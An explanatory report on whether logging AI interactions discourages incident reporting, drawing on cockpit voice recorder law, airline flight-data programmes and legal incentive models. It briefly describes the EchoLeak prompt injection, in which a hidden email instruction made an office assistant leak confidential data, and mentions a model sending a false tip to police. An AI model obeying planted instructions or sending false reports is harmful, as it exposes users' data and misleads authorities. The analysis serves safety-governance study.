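# Whether logging AI interactions discourages people and companies from reporting safety incidents

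## How a log could discourage a report

An interaction log is a stored record of what people asked an AI system, what it answered and what it did, including its use of tools such as web browsers, code editors and payment accounts. AI developers keep these logs, as do many businesses that build products on their systems. Safety specialists in aviation, medicine and other hazardous fields have also long relied on voluntary reports, which are accounts of incidents or near misses that no law required the reporter to give. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

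Logging may discourage reports because a log makes it easier to prove what happened, and that proof can get an engineer fired or a company sued. Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when people report, record or search less because they fear how others will use the information. But logging may also encourage reports, since a person who expects the log to expose an event anyway has less to gain by keeping quiet.

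### What a log holds and who can read it

AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on websites, files and accounts, leave the fullest logs. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a complete log contains the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions, any web page or document the agent read, the reasoning it wrote out, the actions it planned and took, and its final answer. An agent also includes software that passes text between the AI model, its tools and its safety filters. Logging each of these parts separately lets an investigator tell which one failed. Time stamps, location data, and anonymised user and session identifiers link the log to a particular time, place and account.

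The EchoLeak flaw shows why investigators want this much detail. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack only in outline. Ezell and colleagues note that the advisories don't show whether Copilot treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or identified it as hostile and complied anyway. A log of the email, the intermediate prompts and the written reasoning would help determine which happened.

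Retention periods for logs vary widely. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs throughout their lifetime and requires those logs to be retained for at least six months, although amendments have postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act's logging articles prescribe no particular fields for tool calls or for changes to an agent's memory, and that six months may pass before anyone recognises a slow attack. Fuller logs also cost more to store and analyse, and they expose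 more private material, a trade-off that *Visibility into AI Agents* raised in 2024.

The developer's staff can generally read the logs the developer stores, and a business that deploys the system may hold its own copy. Users see their side of the conversation, but often not the system's reasoning or the safety filters' output. Everyone else depends on whoever holds the log for access. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news stories and voluntary submissions, and usually contain no logs.

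### What a report adds

A complete log can still leave out the reason for an event. The chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reprints a pilot's account of landing with the wheels up. The pilot missed the unlit gear light in a busy cockpit and could not hear the warning horn through a new noise-cancelling headset. Three people then tried the headsets on the ground and found that they masked the horn completely. A recorder could have captured the horn, but the pilot had to explain why nobody reacted to it.

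Other reports concern events that no one would have thought to look for. Railway signallers ask drivers to make test stops to find out whether the rails are slippery. One driver told the Scottish railways' confidential reporting scheme that he made these stops at reduced speed, so they could not show how a train would brake in normal running. Speed data from such a stop would look unremarkable. An AI company that searches its logs has the same difficulty, because someone must first think of a query and a near miss leaves no harm to suggest one.

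Reports often reveal causes that no machine records. Wright, a researcher, interviewed people who had written to the Scottish scheme and identified 223 causal factors behind unsafe acts like the driver's. Organisation and management accounted for 54.3 per cent of these factors and technical faults for 1.3 per cent. People chose whether to write in, so these shares do not describe every unsafe act on the railway. Many reports also describe only hazards that the operator already understands well and finds hard to avoid.

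A report can also help a company find the relevant log. If a user includes a conversation's identifier in a complaint to OpenAI, the company can find the log of that conversation. Much of the report's value comes from this link, and so does much of the risk to the person who files it, because a short account leads to a timed record of what everyone did. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers need those facts to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to establish what the company knew and when.

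### Employees, companies and outside users

Knowledge of a failure is usually spread across different people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that US aviation authorities' reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that other people had also submitted. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for people in different jobs.

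People and companies that might report an AI incident have different things to lose. An engineer who switched off a safety check fears discipline. Her employer fears fines, lawsuits and a regulator's attention. An outside user may not want strangers to read a private conversation, or may have been breaking the provider's rules when the failure happened.

Protecting one party can leave the others exposed. A company can promise not to fire its engineers for honest mistakes, but an injured customer can still sue the company. A law can waive the company's fine but still let it dismiss the engineer. Their interests can also conflict. The engineer's written report gives a future plaintiff a dated record of what the company knew, so her managers may prefer that she never write it, even if a policy protects her.

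### A simple model of the choice

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) models when people will admit a harmful act to an authority. In the model, a person admits the act if the penalty for admitting it is no larger than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty for getting caught. The same comparison applies to AI incidents once each penalty has two parts.

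Let *P* be the penalty once someone has proved the event, with fines, damages, discipline and lost reputation all counted together. Let *a* be the leniency for reporting, as a share of *P*. Let *q* be the chance that the event surfaces anyway, and *H* the extra penalty for having concealed it. Then:

- Cost of reporting = *P*(1 − *a*)
- Cost of silence = *q*(*P* + *H*)

Someone who cares only about these costs will report if reporting costs them no more than staying silent. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any survey or court record.

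| Situation | *P* | *H* | *a* | *q* | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80 | 15 |
| Log kept but rarely read | 150 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 120 | 40 |
| Log read routinely | 150 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 120 | 140 |
| Log kept, reporters strongly protected | 150 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 15 | 20 |

Without a log, silence has an advantage of 65 over reporting. A log that hardly anyone reads raises *P* from 100 to 150, because a precise record replaces disputed memories, but it barely raises the chance of discovery, so the advantage of silence grows to 80. Self-interest alone favours silence in both cases, so the log deters only people who have another reason to report, such as conscience or a wish to see the fault repaired. An engineer for whom that reason is worth 70 would report if there were no log, but would stay silent if there were one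 that hardly anyone reads.

Routine reading of the log reverses the result. With *P* at 150 and leniency at 0.2, reporting becomes the better choice once *q* passes 0.6. A more damaging log raises that threshold, but never above 1 − *a*, which here is 0.8. If people are nearly certain that someone will find the event, even a very incriminating log gives them a reason to report first. Their choice depends on the chance of discovery they expect, and keeping a log doesn't necessarily make that chance high. In 2026, for example, Anthropic took about two months to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The formula also assumes that a person either files a report or doesn't, but someone who expects exposure can file two bare sentences and leave out the reasons, which the log lacks.

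Strong protection can also make reporting the better choice, even when the company seldom reads its logs. In the last row the chance of discovery is only 0.1, so leniency has to exceed roughly 0.87, and 0.9 is enough. But strong protection weakens deterrence. A person tempted to take a dangerous shortcut will weigh its benefit against the expected loss from reporting it or from staying silent, whichever is smaller. That loss is 120 when the company reads its logs routinely and 15 under strong protection, the same as with no log. This matters a good deal for deliberate shortcuts but little for honest mistakes, which nobody chooses to make.

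Evidence from pollution control fits that worry. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when many states offered legal protection to firms that inspected themselves and reported their own violations. Toxic pollution tended to be lower where states offered limited protection and higher where they offered sweeping immunity. They argue that limited protection encouraged firms to look for problems, while sweeping immunity weakened the incentive to prevent them.

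### Rules that change the costs

Several legal and workplace rules work by changing one of these quantities. A *just culture* policy doesn't punish honest mistakes that people report, but still punishes recklessness and deliberate violations. For example, a warehouse worker who accidentally backs a forklift into a shelf and reports it keeps their job, while a worker who hit the shelf while racing the forklift loses it. The policy raises *a* only for the worker who made an honest mistake, which limits the loss of deterrence. A *safe harbour* is a promise in law that reporting under set conditions reduces or removes a penalty or liability. For example, a tax office might not fine people who declare forgotten income before it asks.

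A *use restriction* lets people use information for one purpose, such as safety analysis, but not for another, such as discipline. A school might let staff view corridor video after a theft but not to check for late teachers. Pilots won such promises about cockpit voice recorders. If people trust the restriction, they expect a smaller penalty from the record.

*De-identification* means removing details that show who reported or who was involved. A clinic newsletter might describe a mix-up over two similar bottles without giving the ward, the date or the nurse's name. Detailed logs weaken this protection because anyone who can search them for the event may be able to find the name. Some organisations therefore appoint a *gatekeeper*, a trusted person or body that alone can link recorded data to a named individual, much as an examinations officer might keep the only list matching candidate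 numbers to names. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a possible pattern for AI reporting. An EU regulation there combines just culture with compulsory de-identification.

*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require the other to turn over relevant records. For example, a shopper who sues a supermarket after slipping on a wet floor can demand its cleaning log. *Privilege* is a legal rule that keeps certain material out of court even when it is relevant, such as a client's letter asking a lawyer for advice. American law also protects documents that a party prepares because it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

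Routine records rarely qualify for either protection. After a data breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, arguing that lawyers had supervised them. The court refused because Premera carried out such audits as a normal part of its business (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*). Courts would probably treat an AI company's everyday interaction logs the same way.

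These rules exist because people want to use the same information both to learn from past events and to hold someone accountable for them. Wei and Heim distinguish these purposes and find that few reporting systems serve both, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose accounts are needed for learning. They suggest that governments may have to build a separate system for each.

### Thinner records, unsearched records and lawyers

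In the model, the evidence is fixed and the only choice is whether to report. In practice, companies also decide how much evidence to create, whether to look at it and who will discuss it.

A company may respond by keeping fewer records. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes this incentive in general terms, and one of its examples of monitoring is a securities firm that tapes its brokers' calls to catch false promises to customers. Taping deters some brokers from lying, but it also preserves evidence against the firm when others lie anyway. If the law holds the firm fully liable however carefully it monitors, that evidence can hurt the firm more than the deterrence helps it, and the firm is then better off without the tapes. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty that is reduced, but still substantial, for firms that monitor and report. An AI company could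 keep less in its logs by shortening retention or omitting the written reasoning. Storage costs and privacy are ordinary reasons to do both, so a short retention period alone doesn't show that a company fears what its logs might reveal.

A company can also keep full records and not search them. The Coors Brewing Company did a costly review of its Colorado brewery and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. It disclosed the finding, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that officials would otherwise never have known about. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model in which searching for violations raises a firm's chance of getting caught.

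A made-up example illustrates Pfaff and Sanchirico's argument. Suppose a leak does 100 of harm and would cost 60 to repair. The regulator has a 0.5 chance of finding it if the firm has investigated and a 0.1 chance if not. A fine of 200 gives a firm that knows of the leak the right incentive to repair it, because the expected fine of 100 exceeds the cost of repair. But a firm that hasn't investigated faces an expected fine of only 20, which is less than the cost of repair, so it has a reason not to investigate. If the regulator can tell which firms investigated, Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine the others more heavily. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency instead offered to waive the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if the firm had found the problem through systematic audits, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60 days, with exceptions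 for repeated violations and serious harm.

The remaining response is to route the discussion through lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. They found that a company's outside lawyers often hire the technical investigators so that legal privilege will cover the work. The lawyers restrict direct contact between the investigators and the company's staff, tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, and routinely refuse to give insurers or regulators anything in writing. Increasingly, they ask for no final report at all. As a result, less is written down as well as less shared, and both the company and others have less to learn from.

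Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can show how such a practice works but not how common it is. They do cite one figure from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, which reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

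## Cockpit voice recorders and the promise not to use them against pilots

A cockpit voice recorder picks up what pilots say to each other and to air traffic control, along with engine noise, alarms and the click of switches. Airliners have carried them since 1966. Pilots have to talk to fly, so the recorder captures their doubts and mistakes whether or not anyone later files a report. Their unions say they accepted this intrusion in return for a promise that only accident investigators would use the recordings. Regulators and courts have since had to assess the unions' warning that breaking this promise would make pilots guarded in the cockpit and less willing to help investigators.

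### The promise and its exceptions

Pilots and investigators did not always understand the promise in the same way. *Case Note 15972* (1998), from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, describes a complaint from a pilots' union whose members had accepted the recorder for accident investigation only. The country's investigators had then printed an edited transcript in a public crash report. The commissioner rejected the complaint, reasoning that publishing findings was part of an investigation and that findings need supporting facts. The investigators had also left out everything unrelated to flying the aircraft.

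The international rule is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards. Under paragraph 5.12, a country investigating an accident may not release cockpit recordings or transcripts for other purposes unless an authority it has designated decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. The authority must weigh a fairly definite benefit, such as evidence for a trial, against a prediction about how other pilots will behave. According to a note in the Annex, people are likely to become reluctant to cooperate if courts or employers use these records.

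The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which represents more than 100,000 pilots, wants ICAO to delete the exception, from the word "unless" onward. IFALPA's *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023) argues that no circumstances justify using a recording outside an investigation, and complains that recordings have turned up in the media and in lawsuits. IFALPA would also withhold transcripts from everyone outside the investigation and allow at most a carefully worded summary in the final report. Deleting the exception would give pilots certainty, which they lack now because someone decides after the crash whether the promise holds. But it would also prevent a court from using a recording that held the only evidence of what went wrong.

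American law protects the audio of a cockpit recording more strictly than the transcript. A federal statute, *49 USC 1114*, forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, to release the audio, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. Under another statute, a party to a lawsuit can obtain the audio in discovery only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit access to people who need the recording for the case, and seal it if it becomes evidence.

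Regulations also forbid the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. But airlines usually own the recorders, and the FAA has no authority over what they do with a recording once they have it back. In 2010, according to the news site AirlineReporter, union contracts let airlines listen only if the FAA or the NTSB was investigating an accident or a major incident.

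### Using recordings for discipline

IFALPA told an ICAO meeting about one alleged breach of the promise. IFALPA's *Use of Information from Flight Data Recorder (FDR)* (2008) describes a flight at a major European airline in January 2004. A senior captain had come to assess the co-pilot. The flight's captain closed the cockpit door to discuss a personal matter with the co-pilot, and the assessor couldn't open it until a technician came. Once inside, the assessor told the captain to repeat the pre-flight briefing. The captain, who had already given it, refused. The assessor suspended him, took command of the flight and had maintenance staff remove the recorder's tape.

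The airline began disciplinary proceedings, and the captain sued with his union's help. In July 2004 a judge ruled the disciplinary measures inadmissible and found that removing the tape had violated Annex 13. This is the pilots' account. The airline's president told IFALPA that removing the tape would let the captain use it in any formal investigation. Both sides agree that a manager took a recording from an aircraft that had not had an accident. IFALPA does not report that anyone played the tape, or that crews behaved differently afterwards. The captain won, but he had to go to court to enforce a promise that airlines were already supposed to keep.

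Six years later, Senator Jim DeMint of South Carolina proposed to let American airlines use recordings in this way. His bill, S.3048, the U.S. Senate's *Pilot Professionalism Assurance Act* (2010), covered voice recorders and flight data recorders, which log an aircraft's movements. Airlines could have used either to:

- discipline or dismiss pilots for endangering passengers
- defend themselves when pilots challenged such decisions
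- monitor an individual pilot's judgement or performance
- require a pilot to take a skills check
- improve passengers' safety or well-being in any other way

The bill would have overridden private contracts, including the union agreements. It would have required airlines to keep the information confidential unless they had to disclose it in legal proceedings. Anyone who tampered with a recorder would have faced up to five years in prison, and a commercial pilot who did so would also have lost their job and licence. Those penalties would have discouraged pilots from disabling the recorder but could not have stopped them from saying less near it.

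The Air Line Pilots Association, a US union, replied that managers would judge conversations out of context and might have motives other than safety. It predicted a "substantial" chilling effect in a statement quoted in Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, DeMint introduced the bill on 26 February 2010, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee the same day and died there. If it had passed, researchers could have looked for changes in behaviour at airlines that began to use recordings for discipline.

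### Two crashes in the Canadian courts

Canadian judges have had to weigh the predicted chilling effect directly. Section 28 of Canada's accident investigation statute makes cockpit recordings privileged in legal and disciplinary proceedings. A judge can still order a recording's release after listening to it in private and hearing from the Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The judge may do so only if, in that particular case, the public's interest in the "proper administration of justice", which mainly means a fair trial, outweighs the reasons for keeping the recording secret.

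In August 2005 an Air France jet landed in Toronto in a thunderstorm, ran off the runway into a ravine and caught fire. Everyone survived, some with serious injuries. Passengers sued, and so did Air France and its insurers. NAV Canada, the air traffic control company, was a defendant in both suits. It blamed the pilots and asked for the cockpit voice recording, but the Transportation Safety Board objected. Justice George Strathy ordered the recording's release in December 2009, and the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld his order in *Société Air France v. NAV Canada* (2010).

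The Board argued that pilots would talk less with an electronic "fly on the wall" in the cockpit, and would tell investigators less if they no longer trusted them to keep information confidential. Strathy found that the argument had "no evidentiary basis". Some countries already published transcripts routinely, and the Dubin Commission, an earlier official inquiry, had concluded that courts could release recordings in appropriate cases without harming safety. He also could not imagine pilots endangering their own lives by withholding critical information because a court might later hear it. The appeal judges said it would have helped the Board to prove that earlier disclosure orders had made pilots less cooperative in later investigations. They also refused to limit disclosure to exceptional cases or to cases where secrecy would cause a miscarriage of justice.

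Strathy's point about self-preservation is persuasive for an emergency, when staying silent could kill the pilot. It is less persuasive for a pilot deciding whether to admit being tired on a quiet flight. It does not apply to an interview after the crash, when the danger has passed and only the pilot's job and reputation are at stake. Disclosure was also unusually easy in this case because one pilot had consented, the other pilot and the airline took no position, and no disciplinary or criminal case was pending.

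The argument came up again almost ten years later, in a case with more opposition. On 29 March 2015, Air Canada flight 624 struck the ground about 740 feet short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm, and 25 people went to hospital. Passengers brought a class action against the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer Airbus, the airport, NAV Canada and others. Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording, and the passengers, the airport and NAV Canada supported the request. Air Canada, both pilots, their union and the Board opposed it.

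The Supreme Court of Nova Scotia's *Carroll-Byrne v. Air Canada* (2019) sets out the sworn evidence on each side. Jean Laporte, the Board's chief operating officer, said that disclosure orders would damage its work. Daniel Cadieux of the pilots' union said that pilots would become "increasingly mindful of what they say in the cockpit", which could affect how they handled problems in flight. Thomas Haueter, an American accident investigator, replied that in more than 50 years the NTSB had found no evidence that disclosure made pilots talk less or witnesses less helpful. Air Canada's crews flew to the United States, where American disclosure rules would have applied after an accident, and nobody offered evidence that this had inhibited them.

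The American comparison is useful but limited, because the NTSB publishes selected parts of transcripts, whereas Airbus wanted the audio as well. An agency can also find no chilling effect because it never ran a study that could detect one.

Justice Patrick Duncan ordered the release of the recording. The pilots, especially the captain, could not remember important details when lawyers questioned them, and Duncan concluded that the recording was the only source for some of those details. He adopted Strathy's reasoning on the chilling effect and added that he had seen little objective evidence that disclosure was eroding the privilege. His order allowed the recording to be used only in the lawsuit and shared only with the parties' lawyers, experts, consultants and insurers.

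Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with Duncan in 2021, as the law firm AHBL noted in *SCC Hears Case on Production of On-Board CVR Following TSB Investigation*. On 25 November 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the Board's final appeal by seven votes to two. In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), the majority found no error that would justify overturning Duncan's decision, but it emphasised the strength of the privilege. Recordings are secret by default, and a party that wants one must show that it contains necessary evidence that isn't available elsewhere. The majority said judges should consider whether pilots could refresh their memories from the Board's report, and should not routinely release recordings just because audio is reliable. The two dissenting judges thought that Strathy's approach, which Duncan had followed, gave too little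 weight to privacy and safety, and they would have sent the case to a different judge.

IFALPA deplored the ruling and predicted that pilots would restrict their conversation. But the majority's test resembles one that Wiszniowski (2011), head of flight safety at the Air Canada pilots' union, had requested in *Safety Chill*. He asked Parliament, at a minimum, to allow disclosure of confidential safety information only as a last resort, with strict limits and the burden of proof on whoever wanted it. The union still opposed disclosure in the Halifax case, so at least part of the disagreement was about whether that case met such a test.

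### The case for access

Injured passengers could read in the Board's public report that the crew of flight 624 had not monitored their altitude and distance from the runway, but the report was inadmissible in court. The pilots could not fill in the gaps from memory, and the Board held the only copy of the cockpit recording. The recording was the best record of what the pilots noticed and decided, and without it the passengers would have had to prove negligence from weaker evidence.

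The Air France case also raised a problem of fairness, because the Board had used the recording to refresh the pilots' memories before the trial. Opposing lawyers could not properly test what the pilots said without hearing the recording. Strathy also thought that lawsuits, like safety investigations, could expose failings and push companies to correct them, so a court needed complete and reliable information.

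Defendants also need access to cockpit recordings, because without them an airport or a manufacturer could have to pay for the pilots' mistake, or pilots could be blamed for someone else's. In AeroSafety World's *Protect the Data* (2011), William Voss, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, argued that under absolute secrecy an innocent aviation professional might go to prison. He also argued that such secrecy would place people in aviation above the interests of justice, and he did not think they should accept that privilege even if they could get it.

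Several things limit how much privacy pilots lose when a court releases a recording. Below 10,000 feet, rules require pilots to discuss only the flight. A judge also listens for private material before releasing anything, and in both Canadian cases the judges found none. The Board's public reports had already disclosed the substance of much of what the pilots said, and the court orders let only people involved in the lawsuits hear the original words.

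Rutger Vossen of the Dutch pilots' association, writing to Voss, objected that every prosecutor will call the data essential and that prosecutors lack the expertise to interpret it. Dutch prosecutors, he wrote, could obtain recordings only if an event was convincingly related to terrorism, murder, manslaughter or hijacking. His objection that every prosecutor will call the data essential is a good argument against letting prosecutors decide for themselves, but it has less force against a judge who listens first and asks what other evidence exists. Voss worried more about courts that demanded confidential safety reports in routine disputes involving no accident, such as a worker's compensation claim. He warned that safety management would end if safety databases became a "hunting ground" for litigators.

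### Two hours or 25

Many cockpit recordings are lost before investigators can retrieve them, regardless of the rules on who may hear them. A standard American recorder holds two hours of sound and records over the oldest part for as long as it has power. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, came down to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) reports that in 2018 the NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten their audio, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more.

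That month a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282. The plane's recorder overwrote the audio too, which made it harder to investigate the crew's difficulties communicating. Godlewski reports in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (2026) that in July 2026 the FAA advised airlines to cut power to the recorder immediately after an incident and to write that step into their manuals.

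The FAA also describes aircraft that flew several more legs before anyone reported an incident. It does not accuse those crews of trying to erase the evidence. A two-hour recorder records over the incident if the report comes too late, whether the crew were busy, did not realise what had happened or wanted the recording gone. An overwritten recording therefore can't show that pilots feared disclosure.

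The longer recording time worried pilots and their unions. Of 114 submissions on the FAA's proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Fourteen individuals and one union feared disciplinary, punitive or criminal action, and some commenters pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to an accident. Four individuals and the Teamsters union warned that crews might censor themselves for fear that employers would misunderstand them. The FAA answered that it could not use recordings to impose penalties and had received no reports that it had misused one. It told pilots to raise concerns about other uses with the airlines, which offered little reassurance to those who feared their employers more than the regulator.

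IFALPA would prefer a recorder that kept only the current flight, and it wants crews to keep a button that erases the recording. It defends the button by citing recordings from American Airlines flight 965 and GOL flight 1907 that reached the media, and airline staff who listened to crews' conversations for internal purposes. IFALPA does want investigators to keep the original recording permanently after an accident. But a near miss may look minor at first, as the one in San Francisco did. A recorder limited to the current flight would lose the recording of a near miss as soon as the next flight began, and a crew could erase it before anyone realised that investigators needed it.

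Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021. The US Congress ordered the change in 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026. The extra cost is at most about $5,200 for each new aircraft. An August 2026 notice, the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives the current dates:

| Aircraft | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
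|---|---|
| New aircraft used by scheduled airlines, and new airliner models with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with fewer than 30 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing aircraft used by scheduled airlines, and existing airliner models with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

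The middle two rows apply only to aircraft that already had to carry a recorder.

### Evidence that pilots fell silent

Nobody in these disputes measured a fall in cockpit conversation, cooperation or reporting after a disclosure, or identified a crew that disabled a recorder out of fear. The evidence for a chilling effect consists of predictions and anecdotes. The predictions come from people, including Cadieux and Wiszniowski, who know cockpits well but also represented pilots in the dispute. The anecdotes, such as the 2004 tape and the leaked recordings, show that people do break the promise, but not that other pilots spoke less afterwards.

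Wiszniowski's article comes closest to addressing voluntary reports. In 2010 a Canadian court ordered that a workplace health and safety committee receive a safety report that a pilot had filed. Wiszniowski warned that pilots would stop filing such reports if they no longer trusted that the reports would stay secret, though he noted that pilots had always contributed them generously. He gave no count of reports before and after the order, which the airline or the union could have made.

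Pilots may have been affected despite the lack of evidence. Courts have released few recordings, so any effect might be too small to notice. A direct test would compare ordinary cockpit conversations before and after a disclosure, but under the promise neither researchers nor managers have access to those recordings. Cooperation with investigators should be easier to check. The Canadian Board could have looked for shorter interviews or more refusals after the 2009 order, but at the 2019 hearing it still relied on its officer's opinion. This weakens its claim considerably, because no one was better placed to find the evidence.

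The Canadian judges had good grounds to reject the Board's prediction where there had been a serious crash, a judge had listened to the recording first, and an order kept it within the lawsuit. Their rulings are much weaker evidence about what happens when an employer can listen at will. DeMint's bill would have let managers listen to recordings of ordinary flights without going through a judge, and the Canadian rulings give no reason to think pilots would have talked freely under it.

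## Routine recording beside voluntary reports in airlines and railways

Many airlines analyse data on how their aircraft moved during routine flights, looking for signs of risk, under a voluntary programme called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Many of the same airlines ask pilots to report mistakes and hazards through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). This combination resembles an AI company's position more closely than the cockpit voice recorder does, because managers seldom hear ordinary cockpit conversations. Under FOQA, the airline reads the data routinely, and the pilots whose flights it records also decide whether to write a report.

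### How flight-data monitoring works

An airline that runs a FOQA programme needs the FAA's approval only if it wants protection from penalties. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance that the FAA still lists as active, describes the usual procedure:

1. Sensors measure the aircraft's speed, rate of descent, engine power and so on, and a quick access recorder stores the readings. Some recorders hold more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, most of them taken once a second.
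2. Maintenance staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits it wirelessly.
3. Software hides anything that could identify the crew and compares the readings with limits the airline has chosen. A reading beyond a limit is an *exceedance*. An airline might flag any descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach, or any bank steeper than 45 degrees, and treat 60 degrees as more serious.
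4. Analysts check that the exceedance was real. A faulty sensor can produce a false one. So can a pilot who moves across to a parallel runway, because the data show an aircraft leaving the path to its original runway.
5. A team of pilots and airline staff reviews the event. The team may add it to a database of trends, have mechanics inspect the aircraft or decide that it needs to hear from the crew.
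6. If the team needs the crew's account, the gatekeeper looks up who was flying and contacts them.

The gatekeeper is usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, and can look up names only for a limited period. Nobody may approach a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper normally makes the approach, so a pilot who flew badly hears about it from a colleague instead of a manager. Unions had pressed for such a role. In *Security of Recorded Information*, a paper from the Air Line Pilots Association, Fenwick (1999) discussed the need for pilots to help analyse recorded data and warned that investigators could lose access to the data if it wasn't secure.

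The airline loses little by keeping names out of the analysis. According to the FAA's guidance, data from many flights have been more useful for finding root causes than a detailed record of one. For example, an analyst can compare the steepest descents below 2,000 feet by airport and aircraft type without knowing any names. If every type of aircraft descends steeply at one airport, the problem may lie in how controllers direct traffic there. If only one type does, the analyst will look at that aircraft or at how its pilots train.

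Two federal rules protect the data. Section 13.401 of the aviation regulations prevents the FAA from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Part 193 restricts what the FAA can release to the public. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) applied Part 193 to flight data. An FAA order (2023) on ASAP reports requires any other agency that receives them to promise in writing to follow the same rules. A separate statute, which PolicyRisk summarises, also exempts both kinds of record from freedom-of-information requests.

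These rules bind the government but don't stop an airline from using its own data to discipline a pilot. For protection against that, pilots rely on the agreement their union negotiates and on the gatekeeper's control of the names.

### How ASAP handles a report

American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA started the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994. Programmes at other companies now also cover mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers.

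A committee with one member each from the company, the union and the FAA decides what happens to a report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the members must reach a consensus, meaning a decision that each finds acceptable even if it is nobody's first choice. If they can't agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides alone. A 2018 law, reprinted in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, tells them to presume that a report qualifies. They must still exclude it if it involves:

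- a crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification
- reckless conduct, meaning gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it
- a deliberate breach of the rules, except in some emergencies
- something the employee did outside the job

The committee may also exclude a report if the same person has already gone through corrective action for a similar violation with the same cause.

If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The committee may ask for training or counselling, which should stay off the employee's personnel file, and it excludes the report if the employee doesn't complete it. If the committee excludes a report because of crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, both the FAA and the company can use the whole report as evidence. If it excludes a report for any other reason, the FAA may use only basic information about the event,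 such as the date, flight number and apparent violation, to start its own investigation.

Even an accepted report doesn't protect an employee from discipline based on evidence the company obtained elsewhere, though a union can negotiate stronger terms. Adams and Reese's *Voluntary Safety Reports and Employee Discipline* cites a 2015 letter from the FAA's chief counsel about UPS employees who filed reports only after learning that the company was investigating them. The committee accepted the reports, but the chief counsel concluded that FAA guidance didn't stop UPS from disciplining the employees on independent evidence.

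This exception covers more events as a company records more. If managers could search flight data by name, they could find independent evidence of many of the events that pilots report, and ASAP would give pilots very little protection. The gatekeeper prevents most such searches. An AI company that lets managers search its interaction logs by employee has no such barrier, so a promise not to use the report itself would reassure its engineers much less.

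### One bad approach in both systems

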